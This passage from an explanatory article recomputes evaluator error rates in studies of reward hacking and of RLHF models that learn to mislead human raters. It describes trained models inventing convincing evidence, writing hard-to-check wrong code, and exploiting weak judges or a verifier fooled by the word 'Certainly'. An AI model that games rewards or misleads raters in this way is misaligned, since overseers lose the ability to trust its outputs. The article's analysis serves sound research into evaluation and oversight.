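| Earlier checkpoint, questions both get wrong | 108 of 180 (60%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Later checkpoint, questions both get wrong | 108 of 180 (60%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Earlier checkpoint, questions only it gets wrong | 42 of 320 (13%) | 96 of 320 (30%) |
| Later checkpoint, questions only it gets wrong | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
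| Earlier checkpoint, all wrong outputs | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Later checkpoint, all wrong outputs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

In both columns, the overall false-positive rate doubles and the standardised false-discovery rate rises from 25% to 40%. But on the shared questions, the false-positive rate stays at 60% in one column and doubles in the other. Only the rate on the shared questions shows whether the model is getting different questions wrong or its wrong answers look different.

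The restricted comparison leaves out 340 questions that only one checkpoint answered correctly. In 20 of these, the later checkpoint was the one that answered wrongly. Although there are few of them, these 20 would be the most interesting questions if training had replaced correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. If the rater approved all 20 wrong answers, that would be important evidence about the training, and the comparison would not include it.

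The comparison on shared errors also leaves out every correct output, so it cannot show whether the raters have become more lenient. A natural addition is to compare approval on the 480 questions that both checkpoints get right. If approval rose about as much on those as on the shared errors, leniency would be a likely explanation.

Shared errors can also be scarce. The later checkpoint has only 200 wrong outputs, so the comparison can use at most 200 questions, and two very accurate checkpoints may share too few errors for a useful comparison. Sampling several outputs per question helps, because a model that answers a question correctly on 80% of attempts has a 97% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 16 attempts. Researchers can then average the false-positive rate over questions on which both checkpoints have some wrong outputs, giving each question the same weight for both checkpoints.

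Even then, the answers may differ in ways unrelated to exploitation. One checkpoint might misread a question completely while the other makes a small slip near the end. In Zhou and colleagues' study, how often verifiers caught errors depended more on the model that wrote the answer than on the difficulty of the problem, so holding the questions constant may remove less of the difference than researchers hope. To learn whether the later checkpoint's errors are subtler or just better presented, researchers would have to classify the errors, for example by having experts who know the correct answer record what went wrong and where.

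### Verifiers during training

Similar problems affect studies that follow a verifier through training. These studies usually have many more checkpoints than studies of human raters, but the model's accuracy changes throughout, partly because of the verifier's verdicts.

In an April 2026 experiment included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained the language model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In two of the runs, a second language model judged whether a program would pass its tests. One judge had 4 billion parameters and the other had 30 billion. During training, the researchers tracked precision and recall (the true-positive rate) by comparing the judges' verdicts with the actual test results.

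| Source of reward | Recall during training | Precision during training | Best score on real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | Above 90% | Clearly lower than the larger judge's | 0.704 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | Above 90%, slightly below the smaller judge's | About 85% | 0.871 |
| The tests themselves | | | 0.900 |

The smaller judge's F1 score was between about 0.72 and 0.85 across the checkpoints. With recall between 90% and 100%, this implies a false-discovery rate between about 20% and 44%. The model trained with this judge received much higher rewards in training than the model trained with the larger judge, but its programs did worse on the real tests.

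The researchers recommend raising a verifier's precision even if recall falls. In their appendix, however, they warn that each judge was measured on the outputs of the model trained with that judge, and that precision depends on how many of those outputs are correct. Part of the gap in precision may therefore come from the models and not the judges, which makes it less certain that the smaller judge's wrong approvals held the model back.

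The imaginary rater shows how large this effect could be. If it always approved 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its precision would be 88% on a model with 70.4% accuracy and 95% on one with 87.1% accuracy. A weak judge could also produce a weak model, which would lower the judge's measured precision further, so it is hard to tell how much of a low precision comes from the judge's own errors. Each judge was also used in only one training run. A fairer test would save outputs from both models at several checkpoints, have both judges assess all of them, and report each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on each set.

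Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation directly using a rate with approvals in the denominator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, rewarding it for the checklist items that a judge credited to each answer. A panel of three stronger language models supplied the reference verdicts. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the researchers took the items that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

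With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Larger models trained with the weak judge on medical questions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Counting only new credits helps isolate what training has just taught the model, but the share of those credits that are wrong still depends on how fast the model is actually improving. Suppose a judge always credits 90% of the items that an answer newly satisfies and 6% of the items it does not satisfy. Early in training, the model comes to satisfy 100 out of 1,000 items without credit so far. The judge credits 90 of these and 54 of the other 900, so 38% of the new credits are wrong. Later, when progress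 has slowed, the model comes to satisfy only 40 out of 1,000. The judge credits 36 of these and 58 of the other 960, so 62% are wrong. The share has risen almost as much as in the medical run, even though the judge's false-positive rate has stayed at 6%.

Other results show that the weak judge did become more generous. Its scores kept rising until at or near the end of training, after the panel's had levelled off. If accuracy is steady and approvals rise, t or f must have risen. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore have good evidence of exploitation. But the rise from 39% to 65% probably overstates how much easier the judge became to fool, because slower progress would have raised the share anyway.

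*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) comes closest to the hidden exploitation, in an experiment with an exact checker. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems using deliberately flawed verifiers. At each step, they estimated the verifier's false-positive rate by comparing its verdicts on 256 new answers with the true results. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. The model's true accuracy also rose, from about 20%, but levelled off below the roughly 90% that models reached with an exact verifier.

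Another flaw made the verifier accept every answer containing the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for that run. If every answer contained the word by then, the false-positive rate would be 100% and the false-discovery rate 36%. If the model's accuracy were 20%, a verifier that accepted all correct answers and 14% of wrong ones would also have a false-discovery rate of 36%. The false-discovery rate could therefore be the same at the start and end of a run even if the verifier went from rejecting most wrong answers to accepting all of them.

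The false-positive rate at the first checkpoint doesn't reliably predict the rate at later ones either. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers than the verifier that allowed them on both sides, but its false-positive rate still rose to nearly 100%, and the trained models ended up less accurate.

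## Recomputing the rates in the Wen et al. study

In a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Wen and colleagues reported how often raters approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF. They did not report what share of the approved outputs was wrong, but their other summary figures are enough to estimate it.

### What the raters judged

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers kept two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that received the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises, and the model had to solve them in Python.

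Before RLHF, the researchers fine-tuned each starting model to imitate good examples, using 531 answers with arguments for the questions and 2,148 programs for the exercises. For RLHF, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained the question-answering model twice, with a different reward each time, and the programming model once, so the study has three settings.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
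|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Deepseek-Coder-7B |
| Source of reward | A model fitted to 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments | A model fitted to 38,716 human choices between pairs of chatbot replies | Passing the two simplest unit tests |
| Raters | 35 freelancers | The same 35 | 10 students |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

The programming reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, about the same as the correlation between two raters (0.63). The correlation between the raters' verdicts and the full set of unit tests was 0.49.

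The researchers first hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and asked each person to judge ten practice outputs. They dropped people who performed badly, including some who agreed with all of the model's arguments. This selection probably lowered the false-positive rate at both checkpoints, so the rate may be higher among ordinary crowd workers than in the study.

In each setting, raters judged outputs from both checkpoints on 250 questions or problems. Both checkpoints were right on about 100 of these, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate accuracy, approval and evaluation error on ordinary outputs.

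### The reported false-positive rates

| | False-positive rate | Evaluation error rate | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The paper's abstract describes the false-positive rate as increasing "by 24.1%" on questions and "18.3%" on programming. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate on questions rose by 59% with the task-specific reward and 50% with the general reward, and the rate on programming rose by 62%.

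Gizmodo treated the figures as relative increases, reporting that people were 24 percent more likely to approve a wrong answer after training and 18 percent more likely to approve faulty code. A 24 percent relative increase from 41.0% would give 51%, but the rate after training was 65.1%. For programming, an 18 percent relative increase would give 35%, but the rate after training was 47.9%.

To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong. The sampling plan implies about 100 such questions in each setting. If each output received one verdict and the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the 24.1-point rise would run from about 11 to 38 points, and the interval for programming from 5 to 32. Using the same questions for both checkpoints may make the true intervals narrower, while repeated verdicts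 from only ten programmers may make them wider. The size of the change is therefore much less certain than its direction.

The two question-answering settings also indicate how uncertain these rates are. Both began with the same model, but its false-positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The difference probably comes from the sampled questions and the raters' verdicts, because the question set depended partly on which trained model the researchers were comparing with the original.

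#### What 50% means with two answers

On the question-answering task, raters had to pick which of two answers was correct. When the model had chosen the wrong one, a rater who picked at random would agree with it half the time. Before the model was trained, raters did slightly better than chance, agreeing with the wrong answer 41.0% and 46.7% of the time. After training, they did worse than chance, at 65.1% and 70.2%.

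The 50% benchmark is approximate. An "unsure" verdict counts as disagreement, so raters who were unsure 10% of the time and otherwise guessed would have a false-positive rate of 45%. The wrong option was also the most popular distractor, and some raters might have chosen it without reading any argument. Giving other raters the same questions and passages without the model's answer would provide a better benchmark.

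For programming, 50% has no such meaning, because raters judged one program at a time and someone who could not tell whether a program worked might approve or reject nearly everything. The 47.9% is therefore informative mainly in comparison with the earlier 29.6% and with the share of correct programs that raters approved.

#### How confident the raters were

The cut-off for approval matters more for programming than for questions. After training, raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence when judging questions, but for programs the increase was mainly in verdicts at 75% confidence. If the researchers had required 100% confidence for an approval, the increase for programs would probably have been much smaller.

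The payments may have contributed to the rise, because a guess at 75% confidence never paid programmers less than "unsure" did. The payments were the same at both checkpoints, so they can't explain the rise by themselves. But if programmers were more doubtful about the later checkpoint's programs, the payments could have led them to approve some of those programs instead of answering "unsure".

### Recovering the table from three summary rates

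Readers can reconstruct a study's four-cell table from its accuracy (c), approval rate (A) and evaluation error rate (E). Let W be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and M the share that are correct but rejected.

1. The evaluation error rate includes both kinds of mistake, so E = W + M.
2. Raters approve every correct output except those they wrongly reject, and they also approve some wrong ones. The approval rate is therefore A = c − M + W.
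3. Rearranging this gives W − M = A − c.
4. Adding the equations for W + M and W − M gives 2W, and subtracting them gives 2M.

The results are:

wrong approvals = (E + A − c) / 2

wrong rejections = (E − A + c) / 2

When the model is 50% accurate, the imaginary rater approves 60% of outputs (A) and misjudges 20% (E). Wrong approvals are therefore (20 + 60 − 50) / 2 = 15% of outputs, and wrong rejections are (20 − 60 + 50) / 2 = 5%. These match the 150 and 50 outputs in the original table of 1,000.

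Dividing the wrong approvals by the appropriate totals gives both rates:

false-discovery rate = (E + A − c) / 2A

false-positive rate = (E + A − c) / 2(1 − c)

For the imaginary rater, these are 30 / 120 = 25% and 30 / 100 = 30%.

All three summary figures must describe the same outputs with the same weights. If any of the four cells comes out negative, the figures don't meet this condition. Rounding each figure to the nearest whole percentage point can also make the estimate of wrong approvals off by up to 0.75 points.

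### Where the extra approvals went

The formulas for wrong approvals and wrong rejections also apply to changes in these quantities. Wen and colleagues give the changes in approval and evaluation error in their text and say accuracy barely improved. If accuracy did not change, wrong approvals and wrong rejections changed as follows, in percentage points of all outputs.

| | Evaluation error rate | Approval rate | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections |
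|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +15.6 | +6.0 | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Questions, general reward | +7.4 | +9.4 | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Programming | +14.4 | +14.3 | +14.4 | 0.0 |

For the general reward, Wen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Including this fall raises the estimated increase in wrong approvals from 8.4 to 9.3 points and puts the estimated fall in wrong rejections at 1.9 points. Each point of lost accuracy adds half a point to the estimated change in wrong approvals and subtracts half a point from the estimated change in wrong rejections.

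If raters had simply become more lenient, wrong rejections should have fallen. For programming they did not change, so the whole net increase in approval came from wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong rejections fell slightly, as expected from leniency, but wrong approvals rose about five times as much.

With the task-specific reward, raters approved more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. The approval rate rose by only 6.0 points because the extra rejections of correct answers offset nearly half of the extra approvals of wrong ones. This reward produced the largest increase in evaluation errors of the three, although its effect looks the smallest when measured by approval rate alone.

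The outputs suggest why raters missed more errors. Both question-answering checkpoints invented evidence, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The earlier model could also begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, a rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

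The trained programming model's incorrect programs had more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, which are small named parts that make code easier to follow. They also had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who could not follow a program had to rely on their own simple tests, which the program often passed.

Two checks make it unlikely that a few careless raters produced the results. Evaluation error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programming. The average increases were statistically significant, though only barely for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters. The raters also didn't make less effort. They used the full three minutes for questions at both checkpoints, and their average time on a program rose from 540 to 558 seconds. The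 check on individual raters used the evaluation error rate, so it doesn't show how many had a higher false-positive rate.

### Estimating the false-discovery rates

The false-discovery rate requires the levels of accuracy and approval, not just their changes. However, accuracy and the evaluation error rate alone are enough to show whether most approvals were wrong. Accuracy is the sum of correct approvals and wrong rejections, and the evaluation error rate is the sum of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Subtracting one from the other removes the wrong rejections:

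c − E = correct approvals − wrong approvals

If the evaluation error rate is higher than the model's accuracy, more than half of the approved outputs are wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give approximate accuracies in their critique of the study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They put the original question-answering model's accuracy at about 52% before training and about 50% after training with the general reward. They also measured an accuracy of about 35% for the released programming model before RLHF, which they call similar to the original result.

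With the general reward, correct approvals exceeded wrong ones by about 11 percentage points before training (52% − 40.8%) and by only 2 points after it (50.2% − 48.2%). With the task-specific reward, if accuracy stayed at 52%, correct approvals went from 9 points above wrong ones to 6.5 points below. For programming, they went from nearly 4 points above to almost 11 points below. In the last two cases, most approved outputs were wrong after training.

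The next table gives estimates of the rates themselves, based on the assumption that each earlier false-positive rate applied to all wrong outputs, not just those on shared questions. Each later rate is the earlier rate plus the estimated change. Accuracy falls by 1.8 points with the general reward and otherwise stays constant. Counts are per 1,000 outputs.

| | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate | Model's error rate |
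|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward: before | 288 | 197 | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| Questions, task-specific reward: after | 240 | 305 | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Questions, general reward: before | 336 | 224 | 47% | 40% | 48% |
| Questions, general reward: after | 337 | 317 | 64% | 48% | 50% |
| Programming: before | 229 | 192 | 30% | 46% | 65% |
| Programming: after | 229 | 336 | 52% | 59% | 65% |

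The later false-positive rates are estimates for all wrong outputs, so they can differ from the published figures for shared errors (65.1%, 70.2% and 47.9%). They differ by 2 to 7 points, which is small for samples of this size.

These estimates do not depend heavily on the assumed starting point. Moving the earlier false-positive rate up or down by 10 points would change each false-discovery rate by less than 3 points. A 3-point error in accuracy would change the false-discovery rates by about 2 to 4 points. Both checkpoints' rates would move in the same direction, so the estimated increases would be more stable than the rates themselves.

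With the general reward, the false-discovery rate after training was within 2 points of the model's error rate, so approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. With the task-specific reward, the false-discovery rate was 56% and the error rate was 48%, so approval had become a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Approval of programs still gave some information, since 59% of approved programs were wrong compared with 65% of all programs.

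### Why both rates rise here

When accuracy is constant, the odds that an approved output is wrong can change only if the raters' approval rates change. Programming is the simplest case because raters approved 229 correct programs at both checkpoints. The number of wrong programs they approved grew from 192 to 336, a factor of 1.75. The total number of wrong programs did not change, so the false-positive rate grew by the same factor. The odds that an approved program was wrong also grew by that factor, from 192:229 to 336:229.

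With the general reward, the odds that an approved answer was wrong grew by a factor of 1.41. The 1.8-point fall in accuracy accounts for about a fifth of this increase on a logarithmic scale, and changes in the raters' judgement account for the rest. The false-discovery rate therefore slightly overstates how much their judgement changed in this setting, but not by enough to alter the conclusion.

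The false-positive and false-discovery rates could have diverged in the study's control experiment, because accuracy improved when the researchers rewarded the model only for correct outputs. Raters judged answers to 160 questions chosen at random from the original 250. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, which suggests the choice of reward caused much of the original increase.

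### The critique of the training

Chandna and colleagues question whether the training that produced the outputs was realistic, though they do not dispute the human verdicts. Using the original code, they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward and at first saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly, as before. But their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of answers. The released model from before RLHF similarly chose B 88.5% of the time.

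They traced the problem to how the code shortened the stories. It gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86% to 88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn how to answer correctly.

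The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage, as the human raters could.

A model's tendency to favour one answer letter could also affect the published rates. A model that nearly always answers B is wrong mainly when the correct answer is A. If the original checkpoints behaved this way, which questions they both got wrong may have depended more on the order of the options than on difficulty. If the two checkpoints favoured different letters, they would have disagreed on most questions. The 50 sampled questions on which only one checkpoint was right would then carry most of the weight in the approval and evaluation error rates, making those rates less precise than a sample of 250 suggests.

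The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to read. They did not rerun this training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

For the general reward, they fixed the experiment by giving both the model and the reward model the full stories. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can handle longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so the model was no longer gaining reward while losing accuracy.

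A further run kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text is therefore a good explanation for the lack of learning, but the result conflicts with the critique's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward exploitation. Changing the model or prompts was enough to remove the original pattern even with the stories cut. Chandna and colleagues could not separate the effects of those two changes because each full-length run needed eight high-end processors for about three days and they had a small computing budget.

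### The original researchers' reply

Wen et al. replied in the forum version of the critique (2025). They said they had deliberately given the reward models flaws to imitate flawed supervision, but had not intended the model to deceive people. They had not prompted it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that using a reward the model can exploit does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional.

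They also defended the experiment as realistic, saying that reinforcement-learning software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts. They hid the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long document, and pointed to earlier experiments in which the judges couldn't read the passage either.

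The reply makes a convincing case that nobody had to ask for misleading arguments to get them. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that this was a standard RLHF pipeline. The original paper mentioned neither the shortened stories nor the missing passages, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally try to give the model enough information to find them. The human results are therefore good evidence that training can make errors more convincing when the reward cannot detect them, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

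### Rising accuracy without human ratings

Chandna and colleagues did not collect human ratings for their reproduction or for the repaired models. Their result shows that accuracy can improve when the model and the reward model have the full text, but not whether raters would find the remaining wrong answers more or less convincing.

The choice of rate would matter a great deal in such a test. The next table shows hypothetical combinations of approval rates estimated from the original general-reward experiment and accuracies from the repaired one.

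| | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 65% | 47% | 43% |
| After training, if raters judged as before | 72% | 65% | 47% | 22% |
| After training, if errors became as convincing as in the original study | 72% | 67% | 64% | 27% |

If wrong answers became as convincing as in the original study, the false-positive rate would rise by 17 points and the false-discovery rate would fall by 16. Even if raters approved every wrong answer after training, and still approved 67% of correct ones, the false-discovery rate would be 37%, below its starting value of 43%.

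Collecting the missing ratings would take a larger sample of questions than before. The later checkpoint was 72% accurate, so researchers would need about 360 questions to find 100 that it got wrong. To find 100 that both checkpoints got wrong, they would need about 700 if the errors were unrelated, or fewer if the checkpoints tended to fail on the same questions. QuALITY already has gold labels, so the researchers could identify these questions before collecting any ratings.

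## Finding the denominator in a published figure

Many studies publish a single percentage for wrong approvals, without the other summary figures that made it possible to reconstruct the results of Wen and colleagues. Readers can still learn a good deal from such a percentage in five steps:

1. Find the denominator. Restate the figure as "x out of every 100 ..." and fill the gap from the paper's definitions, axis labels or counts, because the name of a rate is not a reliable guide.
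2. Find the model's accuracy on the outputs that raters or verifiers judged.
3. Check whether the researchers fixed the share of wrong outputs, for example by drawing a balanced sample or planting errors. If they did, a false-discovery rate describes the test set and not the model's ordinary outputs.
4. Convert the figure into the rate that answers the question, if the paper supplies the other numbers this requires.
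5. If it doesn't, work out which values are still possible.

The denominator matters because a reader can calculate at least five different percentages from the original table of 1,000 outputs, and four of them have the same numerator, the 150 wrong approvals.

| What the figure describes | Divides by | Imaginary rater |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the rater approved | Wrong outputs | 150 / 500 = 30% |
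| Approved outputs that were wrong | Approved outputs | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Outputs that were both wrong and approved | All outputs | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |
| The rater's mistakes that were wrong approvals | The rater's mistakes | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Rejected outputs that were correct | Rejected outputs | 50 / 400 = 12.5% |

A sentence such as "false positives made up 15%" fits the third row, but a hurried reader could mistake it for either of the two rows above. The next table shows how to convert the first four figures, where W is the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved, and s is the share of the rater's mistakes that are approvals of wrong outputs.

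| Published figure | Other figures needed | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (f) | Accuracy (c), true-positive rate (t) | f | (1 − c)f / (ct + (1 − c)f) |
| False-discovery rate (d) | Accuracy, approval rate (A) | dA / (1 − c) | d |
| W | Accuracy, approval rate | W / (1 − c) | W / A |
| s | Accuracy, approval rate, evaluation error rate (E) | sE / (1 − c) | sE / A |

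For the imaginary rater, s is 75% and E is 20%, so wrong approvals are 0.75 × 0.20, or 15% of outputs. Dividing by 0.50 and 0.60 gives 30% and 25%, as before.

The true-positive rate is often missing. It can't exceed 100%, so setting it to 100% gives the lowest false-discovery rate consistent with a known false-positive rate and accuracy. For the imaginary rater, that minimum is 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%, which is close to the real 25%. Likewise, if a paper gives only the false-discovery rate and the accuracy, setting the true-positive rate to 100% gives the highest possible false-positive rate.

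### Do weaker or stronger models get more wrong programs past the tests?

Two papers that use the same collection of programs appear to give opposite answers to this question. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied systems that repeatedly ask a model for a program until one passes a set of unit tests, using two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests supplied the gold label. A false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

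The paper concludes that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Its main graph shows each model's accuracy on a single attempt on the horizontal axis and its accuracy among programs that passed the original tests on the vertical axis. The vertical axis is therefore precision, and the rate that falls as models improve is the false-discovery rate. The abstract, however, calls this the "false positive rate" and reports a strong correlation with accuracy, without giving the direction.

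Two years later, Iyengar analysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, defining the false-positive rate as the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, this rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models. Stroebl and colleagues had reported a fall in a different rate, but Iyengar describes the new result as replicating a rise they had found.

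Both trends can be real. The next table combines Iyengar's two false-positive rates with invented accuracies of 10% and 85%, assuming that every correct program passes, as in the original study. Stroebl and colleagues left out exercises on which some programs passed the larger set of tests but failed the original ones, so their verifier never rejected a correct program.

| Per 10,000 programs | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o |
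|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented) | 10% | 85% |
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 135 | 465 |
| False-positive rate | 135 / 9,000 = 1.5% | 465 / 1,500 = 31% |
| False-discovery rate | 135 / 1,135 = 12% | 465 / 8,965 = 5% |

Wrong programs from the stronger model are about 20 times as likely to pass as those from the weaker model. Despite this higher false-positive rate, the stronger model's passing programs are less than half as likely to be wrong, because its odds of writing a correct program are 51 times as high.

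This result depends on the invented accuracies, but it holds for a range of them. If Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time, GPT-4o has the lower false-discovery rate as long as its accuracy is above about 70%. If Vicuna-7B is right 20% of the time, that threshold rises to about 84%.

A stronger model's errors may be subtler, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, and affect only unusual inputs. Stroebl and colleagues describe a GPT-3.5 function meant to pick out words of at least four letters. It handled punctuation wrongly, but none of the original tests contained any. They also found that the pattern in their graph came largely from exercises with poor tests, and that it became stronger when they kept only exercises on which the tests' precision was below 90%.

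#### Averages over exercises

The table uses pooled counts, but both papers average over exercises, so it shows how the trends fit together without reproducing either graph. Iyengar also pooled the HumanEval programs and got almost the same rank correlation, 0.98. For the false-discovery rate, the choice can make a large difference. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simplified model that has two kinds of exercise:

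| | Easy exercises | Hard exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exercises | 58% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 13% |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| False-discovery rate | 3.6% | 63% |

The last row can be calculated from the others. Pooling all the programs gives a false-discovery rate of 16%, while averaging over exercises gives 28%. As with the precision ceiling, the average over exercises is the relevant figure for a system that keeps trying until a program passes.

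The same model explains another result in the paper. Stroebl and colleagues found that the "false positive rate" increased with the number of attempts, which they call surprising at first because each attempt is independent of the last. In their simplified model, the tests pass 25% of wrong programs on every attempt, so the actual false-positive rate stays constant. The reported figure increases because the mix of exercises that don't yet have a passing program changes.

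| Attempt | Hard exercises among those still unsolved | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

Most easy exercises drop out after one attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones, where few programs are correct. The false-discovery rate more than triples, even though the tests are as strict as before.

#### Which exercises each paper counted

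Two analyses of the same programs can also differ in which exercises they leave out. Stroebl and colleagues kept 321 MBPP exercises, whereas Iyengar lists 399. Stroebl and colleagues dropped, among others, 28 exercises on which every passing program from every model failed the larger set of tests. They traced most of these failures to a fault in the code that compares answers.

If Iyengar's calculation includes these 28 exercises, correct programs for them count as wrong programs that passed. A strong model writes more correct programs, so this would raise its apparent false-positive rate more. The 28 exercises are 7% of the 399, so they could add about 6 percentage points to the average false-positive rate of a model that solves them 85% of the time, but less than 1 point for a model that solves them 10% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues dropped no HumanEval exercises for this reason,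 so the correlation on HumanEval is better evidence that strong models' wrong programs pass more often.

Each paper's practical conclusion depends on the rate it calculated. Stroebl and colleagues argue that a weak model cannot match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is above the weak model's precision. That argument depends on precision, so the rising false-positive rate does not refute it. Iyengar advises developers to remeasure a verifier's errors whenever they change the model it checks. A falling false-discovery rate would be a poor reason to skip this, because the share of wrong programs that pass can still rise twentyfold.

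### Thirty-nine per cent of the time

Phrases such as "39% of the time" don't state the denominator. In *Who Answers It Better?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and found errors in 52% of the answers. They then showed 12 programmers a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to each of several questions, and the programmers rated 56 pairs in total. The programmers had 20 minutes and could search the web or run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow.

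According to the results section, participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time. The natural denominator is the number of times participants rated an incorrect ChatGPT answer, which would make 39.34% a false-positive rate. The figure doesn't mean 39% of the answers they trusted were wrong. Participants rated correctness on a five-point scale, so the figure also depends on which ratings counted as spotting an error.

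No whole number of cases out of 56 pairs or fewer gives 39.34%. The smallest denominator that does is 61 (24 out of 61). The figure may be an average of percentages across participants or questions rather than a share of the pooled ratings. One version of the abstract also gives 39.34% as the share of the time that participants preferred ChatGPT's answer. In the results, that share is 34.82%, which is not a whole number of cases out of 56 either.

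Even if 39.34% is the false-positive rate, the false-discovery rate can't be calculated, because the paper doesn't give the share of correct answers that participants accepted. A minimum can be calculated, though. The test used eight questions drawn at random from the 517, and ChatGPT was wrong on five of them, or 62.5%. If participants rated all eight equally often and accepted every correct answer, 40% of the answers they accepted were wrong, and accepting fewer correct answers would raise that share. The similarity to 39.34% is a coincidence. If 52% of the answers had been wrong, as in the full sample, the minimum would be 30%.

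The paper also includes a figure with something like approvals in the denominator. Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred to the human ones, 77.27% were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so choosing at random would have made about 62.5% of the preferred ones wrong. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the wrong answers were especially attractive. The smallest count that gives 77.27% is 17 out of 22. If those were the actual numbers, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 57% to 90%, which includes 62.5%.

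The 77.27% would also be different for a typical set of questions, falling to about 69% in the full sample if participants' preferences for correct and wrong answers stayed the same. Preferring an answer isn't quite the same as approving it, because a participant could think both answers were flawed and choose the better one.

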